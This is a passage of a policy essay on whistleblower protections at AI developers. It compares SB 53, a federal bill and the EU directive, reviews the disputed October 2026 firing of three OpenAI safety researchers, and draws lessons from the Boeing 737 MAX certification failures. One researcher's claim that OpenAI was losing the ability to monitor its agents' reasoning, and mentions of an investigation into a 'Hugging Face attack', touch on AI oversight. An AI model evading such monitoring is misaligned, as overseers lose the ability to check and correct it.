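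Under the directive, once a worker shows that she made a protected report and suffered harm at work, the law presumes that the harm was retaliation, and the employer has to prove that it had good reasons for its actions.

However, the law Moberly studied already used the aviation test, and employees still lost over nine cases in ten. A favourable burden of proof does not help someone whose claim fails on a technicality, and the federal bill may create a new one. It allows up to six years to sue in court, but a worker must first complain to the Labor Department, and the aviation rules for those complaints allow only 90 days. Someone who knew only about the six years could miss the first deadline and lose her claim. The bill should set one deadline for both steps, longer than 90 days.

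Lawmakers could also require companies to give dismissed staff written reasons within a week. A company that had already given one explanation would find it harder to invent a better one before trial.

### Remedies

Under the federal bill, a worker who wins gets her job back with the same seniority, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs. If the Labor Department has not decided within 180 days, she can go to federal court and ask for a jury.

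For an engineer who earns $400,000 and is out of work for a year, double back pay would be $800,000. But much of an AI researcher's compensation may be equity, and the bill does not specify whether "back pay" includes it. An engineer who lost $2 million in shares could win her case and still be much worse off. A statute should count lost equity and specify how to value it, since shares in a private company may have no market price.

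California lets workers sue for damages and legal fees and ask a court for an injunction, which could stop the retaliation while the case continues. The state can also fine an employer up to $10,000 for a violation, but that is small for a large frontier developer. Such a company has at least $500 million in annual revenue, so it takes in $10,000 about every ten minutes. The maximum penalty for breaking SB 53's publication rules is much higher, at $1 million.

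AIWI proposes amending the federal bill to add civil penalties of up to $10,000 for individuals and up to 1% of worldwide revenue for companies. A company with $500 million in revenue could be fined up to $5 million, which would give senior executives a reason to check a manager's decision to fire someone who had recently reported a danger. The manager could also be fined personally, though $10,000 might not deter someone on an executive's salary.

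### Anonymity

Anonymity makes it much harder for an employer to punish a worker who reports a problem. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to set up an anonymous internal channel for covered employees. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) explains that the company must update the person who reported every month and give its officers and directors a summary at least every quarter. It must also tell all employees about their rights. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* notes that an officer or director accused of wrongdoing in a report does not receive the summary.

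The monthly updates matter because silence is one reason people give up on internal channels. They also help an employee decide when to go to the government. If she hears in April, May and June that the company is still reviewing her report, she has a good reason to stop waiting.

Under SB 53, an employee may use the reporting channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but the ban on retaliation protects her only if she has "reasonable cause" for that belief. If she sincerely misreads a test result and someone works out who sent the report, the company could punish her for using a channel the law allowed her to use. Applying the good-faith standard to the retaliation ban as well would solve this.

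A manager in a small team may guess who wrote an anonymous report, so the law has to protect people whose names come out. The channel should also let an investigator ask questions without learning who is answering. The AI Office's tool does this for reports to the European authorities, with an encrypted inbox where officials and the whistleblower can exchange messages. The federal bill does not require any anonymous channel.

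### Rewards

None of these laws pays whistleblowers. The Legal 500 notes that someone who exposed an AI company's fraud against the federal government might earn a reward under the False Claims Act, but most safety problems don't involve such fraud.

Rewards seem to have worked against financial fraud, but lawmakers could not simply copy the scheme for AI. Regulators normally pay a share of the penalty they collect, so someone who reported a danger that breaks no law would get nothing. Even where SB 53 applies, a 30% share of its $1 million maximum penalty would be only $300,000, less than a sixth of the equity that Kokotajlo risked. The car-safety programme pays only when penalties exceed $1 million, so a single violation of SB 53 would not qualify under its rules.

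An alternative is to reduce what the whistleblower stands to lose. A public fund paid for by developers could cover the salary and legal costs of a dismissed worker whose complaint passes an initial review, and recover the money from the company if she wins. Workers complained more when unemployment benefits rose, which suggests that such support would encourage reports. It would also give workers less reason to exaggerate than a prize worth millions.

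### Secrecy agreements

A ban on retaliation does little for a worker who thinks she has signed away her right to speak. According to Counsel Stack, SB 53 forbids frontier developers from making or enforcing any "rule, regulation, policy, or contract" that prevents a covered employee from making a protected report. Under the federal bill, no contract could waive a worker's rights, and companies could not require her to go through private arbitration before using them. Court cases are normally public, so a company would find it harder to settle a pattern of complaints quietly. The EU directive also overrides contracts that waive its protections.

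These rules might not have helped Kokotajlo. The agreement he refused to sign would have stopped him from criticising OpenAI in public, while SB 53 and the federal bill protect only reports to managers and officials. A company could still ask departing staff to promise never to criticise it, as long as the agreement allowed protected reports. To prevent a repeat of 2024, lawmakers would have to ban companies from making earned pay or equity conditional on a promise of silence about safety.

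A void clause can also keep workers quiet if they do not know it is void. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* describes the chilling effect of restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements. A simple remedy is to require every such agreement to state on its first page which reports the worker may still make.

### The three dismissals at OpenAI

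Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. On 8 October, the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership disputing the company's reasons for dismissing them.

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He says the company told him it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote, as quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes OpenAI actually fired him because he had warned for months that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

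Balesni also worked on the Hugging Face investigation. He says OpenAI told him that he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking intellectual property. He denies sharing any. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, Wang says the company dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She says she had once needed access to the inbox for her work and could not get the IT department to remove that access afterwards. According to the letter, she opened a sensitive email by accident and told an executive. The letter also says that the researchers coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives, as reported in Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*.

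OpenAI says a thorough investigation found that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It told NPR that they had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In its public statement of 9 October, it described "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". It gave no details, saying that it generally keeps employment matters private and that a public argument would not resolve anything.

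The company denies firing the three researchers for raising concerns and says it has never dismissed anyone for doing so. It says that its staff debate safety every day, and that it supported the researchers' work and encouraged them to challenge ideas. It also says it agreed with the letter's recommendations, including that it keep its promise to bring in outside evaluators. The following month, it announced agreements with four evaluators.

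METR declined to comment on the dismissals. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that twenty House Democrats asked Sam Altman on 31 October to protect whistleblowers at OpenAI. The public evidence does not show which account is right.

### Sharing information with an outside evaluator

The case raises a legal question regardless of who is right. Suppose an engineer who assesses catastrophic risks at a large frontier developer reasonably believes that the company is ignoring one. She tells an evaluator working there with the company's permission. If the company fires her for this, do any of these laws protect her?

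According to the text published by FindLaw, SB 53 protects reports of catastrophic danger only when they are made to certain officials, managers and covered colleagues, so it does not protect reports to outside evaluators such as METR. California's general whistleblower law also covers reports to public bodies that are conducting an investigation, but METR does not qualify because it is a private nonprofit.

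The federal bill comes slightly closer to covering reports to outside auditors and evaluators. It protects reports to "another individual working for the employer" who the engineer reasonably believes can investigate or address the problem. An auditor the company hired might fit this description. An unpaid evaluator probably would not, so engineers would take the most risk by talking to the evaluator with the fewest financial ties to the company.

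The EU directive lets a company appoint an outside party to run its internal reporting channel. A report to an evaluator with that role would count as internal reporting, but an ordinary conversation with an evaluator probably would not.

| The engineer tells | SB 53 | Federal bill, if passed | EU directive, if she reports a breach of EU law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her manager | Protected | Protected | Protected |
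| A government authority | Protected if it is the attorney general or a federal authority | Protected | Protected if it is a competent authority |
| An outside evaluator | Not on the list | Possibly, if the evaluator works for the company | Only if the evaluator runs a reporting channel |
| A journalist | Not on the list | Not on the list | Only in limited cases, such as an imminent danger to the public |

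An engineer who raises a concern with an evaluator may well have raised it with her manager too, and the report to her manager is protected. If she is fired, her case would depend on which conversation led to the dismissal. The company might win if it could prove it fired her only for talking to the evaluator, even if everything she said was true and important.

This gap could undermine an audit law. An auditor depends on employees who can point to the records that matter, and they will be less forthcoming if a conversation with the auditor could cost them their jobs. Lawmakers could close the gap with a short clause:

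> A developer may not punish a worker for giving safety information to an evaluator who has access under a written agreement with the developer or by order of a regulator, if the worker reasonably believes the information is true and relevant to the assessment.

The clause protects the conversation but does not excuse other misconduct. A company could still dismiss someone for reading an executive's email without permission, as long as it could prove that this was the real reason.

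Companies can also prevent some disputes by writing clear rules. In a passage quoted on Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi, the three researchers asked OpenAI to explain how employees may work with outside safety organisations "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". A useful policy would name the approved evaluators, list the information that staff may share without asking, and give them someone to consult about the rest.

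### Trade secrets and model security

Companies have good reasons to worry about what whistleblowers take with them. A description of a new training method could be very valuable to a rival, and a model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it behaves, would let a thief run a copy. Evaluators pose another risk because some work at several competing developers. An employee who thinks she is reporting a danger might also misjudge how sensitive a document is.

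A useful report rarely needs to contain a company's most valuable secrets. An engineer who wants to show that nobody read the safety alerts for 12 days needs the alert records and perhaps a few messages, but not the model's weights or design. A statute could protect the disclosure of whatever is reasonably necessary to explain the danger, but exclude weights, working attack methods and customers' personal data unless an official asks for them through a secure channel.

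When a report needs sensitive evidence, the government could provide an encrypted channel that only a few officials with security clearance can open, or let the whistleblower describe the evidence so that officials can inspect it on the company's premises. The second method is safer because the files never leave the company, but the company could alter them, so officials would have to order it to preserve the records before it learned what they were looking for. An evaluator who receives sensitive information from an employee should have the same duty of confidentiality as if the company had supplied it.

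American law already accepts part of this compromise. Since 2016, a federal statute has given people immunity under trade secret law when they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. But the immunity doesn't cover reports of dangers that break no law, which the AI proposals were meant to cover. The federal bill protects only a "lawful act" of disclosure, so a company might argue that an engineer who revealed a trade secret while reporting such a danger had no protection. Lawmakers should extend the immunity to every report that the new act protects. Otherwise, a company might still be able to sue an engineer over a report even if it could not legally fire her for it.

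## The Boeing 737 MAX: how audit, disclosure and reporting depend on one another

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In 2016 a Boeing engineer had raised two of the problems that led to both crashes. He was one of the employees Boeing paid to check its designs on behalf of the FAA, the American aviation regulator, but he did not tell the agency about them.

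The fullest account is *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation. Its language is harsh, but it relies heavily on Boeing's own emails and presentations.

### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

The FAA lets large manufacturers do much of the work of certifying their own aircraft, under an arrangement called an *organization designation authorization*. Some Boeing engineers represent the FAA and decide whether a design meets its rules. They know the aircraft far better than a visiting inspector, and they see problems early. But Boeing pays them and controls their careers, so they have at least as much reason to please the company as Gujarat's pollution auditors had to please the factories.

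In November 2016, at the height of the MAX's certification, Boeing surveyed these representatives. Of those who answered, 39% perceived "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. A whistleblower later gave the results to the committee. The survey suggests that few complaints would have been poor evidence that the representatives were independent, though it does not show that pressure changed any particular decision.

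The FAA had similar problems. In a draft 2020 survey of its aviation safety staff, 49% of respondents believed that safety concerns would not be addressed, and 34% cited fear of retribution as a reason employees did not report them. The committee also found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own experts and sided with Boeing, so a representative who took a concern to the FAA could not be sure that anyone would act on it.

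### How the software escaped a full review

The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and sat in a different position, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor failed, the software could push the nose down in normal flight.

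Boeing also wanted pilots of older 737s to fly the MAX without simulator training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required such training. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on another 191, so the requirement could have cost Boeing between $200 million and $391 million on this contract alone. A new flight-control system made the requirement more likely.

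In June 2013, Boeing staff therefore planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. According to the minutes of their meeting, if they called it a new function, "there may be a greater certification and training impact". One of the FAA's representatives at Boeing agreed to the plan.

On 30 March 2016, Boeing's managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power to move the aircraft's tail at low speed. A few hours later, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who granted the request did not know about the redesign until after the first crash. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the redesign's approval with its request to the FAA. After the redesign, Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if MCAS failed.

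By then many of the important facts were known to somebody at Boeing, but often not to the people who needed them.

| What some Boeing staff knew | Who did not know |
|---|---|
| In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took over 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and called the result "catastrophic" | The FAA, airlines, other pilots and the chief engineer who approved the redesign |
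| MCAS depended on a single sensor | The same chief engineer |
| MCAS had become more powerful at low speed | The FAA officials who let Boeing remove it from the manual |
| From August 2017, that a warning of disagreement between the two sensors did not work on most MAX aircraft | The FAA, airlines and pilots, until after the first crash |

FAA guidance assumed that pilots would respond to such a fault within four seconds. At least four FAA representatives at Boeing knew about the 10-second test, and none reported it. Boeing had no legal duty to disclose the result. Another representative agreed to postpone repairing the sensor warning until 2020, and Boeing kept delivering aircraft without the repair.

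According to AVweb, the US Transportation Department's inspector general found in 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but that limits in the FAA's guidance and processes had led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. The guidance did not adequately cover new technology in existing aircraft models. An auditor who checked only whether Boeing and the FAA had followed the procedures might therefore have given the MAX a good report. Illinois's audits of AI developers, which mostly check whether a company has followed its own framework, could miss a danger in the same way.

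### What happened to the people who spoke up

In 2015, a representative asked whether the failure of a single sensor could affect MCAS. After a test flight in June 2016, a representative raised concerns about faulty sensor readings and repeated MCAS activation, but Boeing's test pilots and other colleagues discounted these concerns. When another engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue, a colleague replied that he did not think so, although a pilot fighting the system could end up with the aircraft badly out of balance, roughly as later happened in both crashes.

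Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the 737 factory in Renton, near Seattle, warned about a different danger. In June 2018 he wrote to the head of the 737 programme that exhausted staff, late parts and schedule pressure were making the aircraft unsafe, and he recommended a pause in production. It took him more than five weeks to get a meeting. According to Pierson, when he said the military would stop work in such conditions, the programme head replied that the military was "not a profit-making organization". The programme head later wrote that he was already taking action, but gave no details, and Boeing continued to increase production.

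Pierson retired that August. After the first crash he wrote to Boeing's chief executive, discussed his concerns with a company lawyer, and then wrote to every member of the board. The second aircraft crashed less than three weeks later, before the board had replied. Pierson had known nothing about MCAS, and the investigations of the crashes centred on the software rather than the factory. His case shows that Boeing handled a serious warning badly, but not that acting on it would have prevented the crashes.

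A more direct chance came the day before the first crash, when a newly installed sensor on the same aircraft gave false readings and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit recognised what was happening and told the crew to flip two switches that cut power to the tail control. They landed safely. The captain recorded several warning messages in the maintenance log but did not mention the switches. Without this information, the next crew countered MCAS more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea.

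As with TWA Flight 514, a near miss came before the crash, this time by one day rather than six weeks. The captain could not have reported a fault in MCAS by name, because Boeing had removed mention of it from his manual in 2016. That failure of disclosure made a useful incident report less likely in 2018.

The earlier failures were also connected. FAA specialists had less reason to examine MCAS because Boeing had presented it as a minor addition. Boeing's representatives knew enough to correct that impression, but they worked under pressure and had no duty to pass on some of what they knew. Colleagues could dismiss their concerns without anyone outside the company finding out. A stronger rule at any of these points might have exposed the problem. A duty to report the redesign, for example, would have given the FAA a reason to ask for a new failure analysis, even if every engineer at Boeing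 had kept quiet.

### The 2020 reforms

In December 2020, Congress passed the *Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act*, which addressed most of these weaknesses.

**Disclosure.** Manufacturers must tell the FAA about any system that can change an airliner's flight path without a command from the crew, including how it can fail, and must describe the system in the pilots' manuals. They must also report any later discovery or design change that would materially alter what they told the FAA. A manufacturer that knowingly breaks these rules can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

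That fine is small compared with the $200 million or more that Boeing stood to lose on the Southwest contract. The FAA's power to refuse or withdraw a certificate is a much stronger deterrent, provided the FAA is willing to use it.

The FAA delegates some decisions to representatives on an aircraft designer's staff, and it must approve each new representative. Unless the task is routine, it may not delegate decisions about a critical design feature until it has checked the assumptions about how people will respond. These would include an assumption that pilots react within four seconds. Supervisors who interfere with a representative can be fined, and neither the company nor the FAA may forbid representatives to talk to the agency.

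The law did not change who pays the representatives. Its definition of interference covers conflicting duties and "blatant or egregious" behaviour such as threats, so it might not cover a manager who quietly gives a difficult engineer a smaller pay rise. Congress also banned bonuses for FAA staff who meet certification deadlines, but not for staff at manufacturers. Boeing had awarded the MAX's chief engineer company stock partly for keeping to the schedule.

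The law expressly protects employees of aircraft manufacturers and their suppliers who report violations of aviation safety rules to their employer or the federal government. This protection would have done little for someone who reported the 10-second test in 2016, because withholding the result broke no rule. Under the new disclosure duty, a company that conceals a failure it expects to be catastrophic breaks the law, so an employee who reports the concealment is protected. AI lawmakers could likewise extend whistleblower protection by requiring developers to disclose more.

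Congress told the FAA to appoint a 24-member expert panel to examine the safety culture of manufacturers with delegated powers. The members included FAA and NASA staff, airline safety managers, independent engineers, and representatives of pilots' and factory workers' unions. The panel could vote by majority to enter a company's premises, read unredacted records and interview employees. If a company claimed that information was confidential, an FAA official who was not a political appointee would settle the dispute. The FAA had to publish the panel's report, including any dissenting views, within five days of receiving it, and could then suspend a company's delegated powers.

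These terms are much stronger than those OpenAI gave its outside assessors. They also show that a legislature can protect trade secrets without letting the company decide what counts as one.

### What happened after the reforms

The FAA was slow to apply the law. Congress gave it 30 days to convene the panel, but the agency took about two years to name the members. The law also required the FAA to issue a rule making manufacturers run a safety management system with a confidential reporting channel for employees, and send the agency summaries of the reports. The FAA completed the rule in April 2024, more than a year late, although Boeing already had a voluntary system.

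*Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*, published in February 2024, found a "disconnect" between Boeing's senior management and the rest of the organisation on safety culture. Employees, including some who represented the FAA, doubted that the company's reporting systems would protect them from retaliation. Boeing had changed how the representatives were managed to make interference harder. The panel thought this had helped, but managers could still retaliate through pay and layoff decisions.

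By then another MAX had failed in flight. On 5 January 2024, a *door plug*, a panel that fills an unused emergency exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines aircraft shortly after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. Workers at the Renton factory had opened the plug so that others could repair rivets, but had not replaced the four bolts that held it in place or recorded that they had opened it. Boeing's inspectors relied on such records to know what to check, so none looked for the bolts.

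The FAA then spent six weeks auditing production at Boeing and its main fuselage supplier, and said it had found multiple quality-control failures at both. The New York Times reported that Boeing had failed 33 of 89 checks. The audit shows that problems were easy to find once inspectors looked closely. It doesn't establish that quality had become worse, because the FAA had not run the same checks before the accident.

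In June 2025, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, blamed Boeing for failing to give factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight. It also criticised the FAA, whose routine audits had not made Boeing correct repeated problems with recording the removal of parts. The FAA had been auditing the factory for years, so audits were clearly not enough to get these problems fixed.

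In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for violations around the time of the accident. Among other things, it alleged that a Boeing employee had pressured one of the FAA's representatives to approve a MAX so that Boeing could deliver it on time, even though the representative believed it did not meet the standards. Congress had banned such interference almost three years before the alleged violations began.

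The most expensive consequence for Boeing was probably the FAA's refusal to let it build more than 38 MAX aircraft a month. The FAA raised the limit to 42 in October 2025. By then it had also started letting Boeing issue final safety certificates for some aircraft again, alternating weeks with the FAA's own inspectors. Boeing therefore entered 2026 with part of its delegated authority restored but its production still capped. AVweb's *Senate Panel Advances FAA Safety Review* reports that a Senate committee has advanced a bill for an independent review of how the FAA itself manages safety.

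### Did the tools fail, or were they too weak?

A pessimist could conclude that audits, disclosure and protected reporting don't work against strong commercial pressure. Boeing's representatives reportedly faced undue pressure both before and after the reforms. Investigators for the Senate Commerce Committee, working from whistleblowers' evidence, also concluded that Boeing had inappropriately influenced the FAA's post-crash simulator tests of how fast pilots reacted to an MCAS failure.

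Commercial pressure also affected Congress. The 2020 law barred the FAA, after two years, from certifying new airliners that lacked a modern system for ranking cockpit warnings. The last two versions of the MAX missed the deadline, and in December 2022 Congress exempted them in return for other safety improvements across the MAX fleet.

The other explanation is that the tools were too weak when Boeing designed the MAX, and that the reforms came too late to prevent the door-plug failure. This fits the history of MCAS better. Boeing's representatives had no good way to challenge colleagues who dismissed them, and Boeing had no duty to disclose the 10-second test. Because there was no strong disclosure rule in 2016, the case is not evidence that such rules fail.

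The door-plug failure is a fairly indirect test of the reforms. The new disclosure rules dealt with aircraft design and would not have revealed four missing bolts. The law's expert panel and reporting channel for staff might have helped, but the FAA had finished neither by January 2024. The ban on interference was already in force, however, so if the FAA's allegation is right, the ban failed to prevent the pressure it was meant to stop. The proposed fine was less than 2% of what Boeing once stood to lose on the Southwest contract.

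Both explanations have some truth. Better information would probably have exposed MCAS, but information did not always lead to action. In an analysis after the first crash, the FAA estimated that the MAX might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing did not correct the software. The FAA let it keep flying while Boeing worked on a correction. The second crash came about three months after the analysis.

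### One company in a very safe industry

Flying became much safer over the decades in which the FAA relied on manufacturers' staff. Arnold Barnett of MIT and a colleague estimated in 2024 that one passenger died per 350,000 boardings worldwide between 1968 and 1977, compared with one per 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022. The later period was the safest they had measured, even though it included both MAX crashes.

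Investigators studied the MAX because it crashed, so their findings do not show that delegated certification always fails. They did not count the times a representative made a manufacturer correct a dangerous design, and such successes leave little public trace. The industry's safety record does not prove that delegation is safe either, because many other changes, perhaps including airline audits and the Aviation Safety Reporting System, also reduced deaths.

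A single case can show the path a warning took and where it stopped, but not how often warnings stop there or how much any one reform would reduce accidents. Congressional staff and accident investigators could trace the 737 MAX warnings only because the staff obtained an estimated 600,000 pages of records and the investigators had legal powers of their own. The outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack had no such powers.
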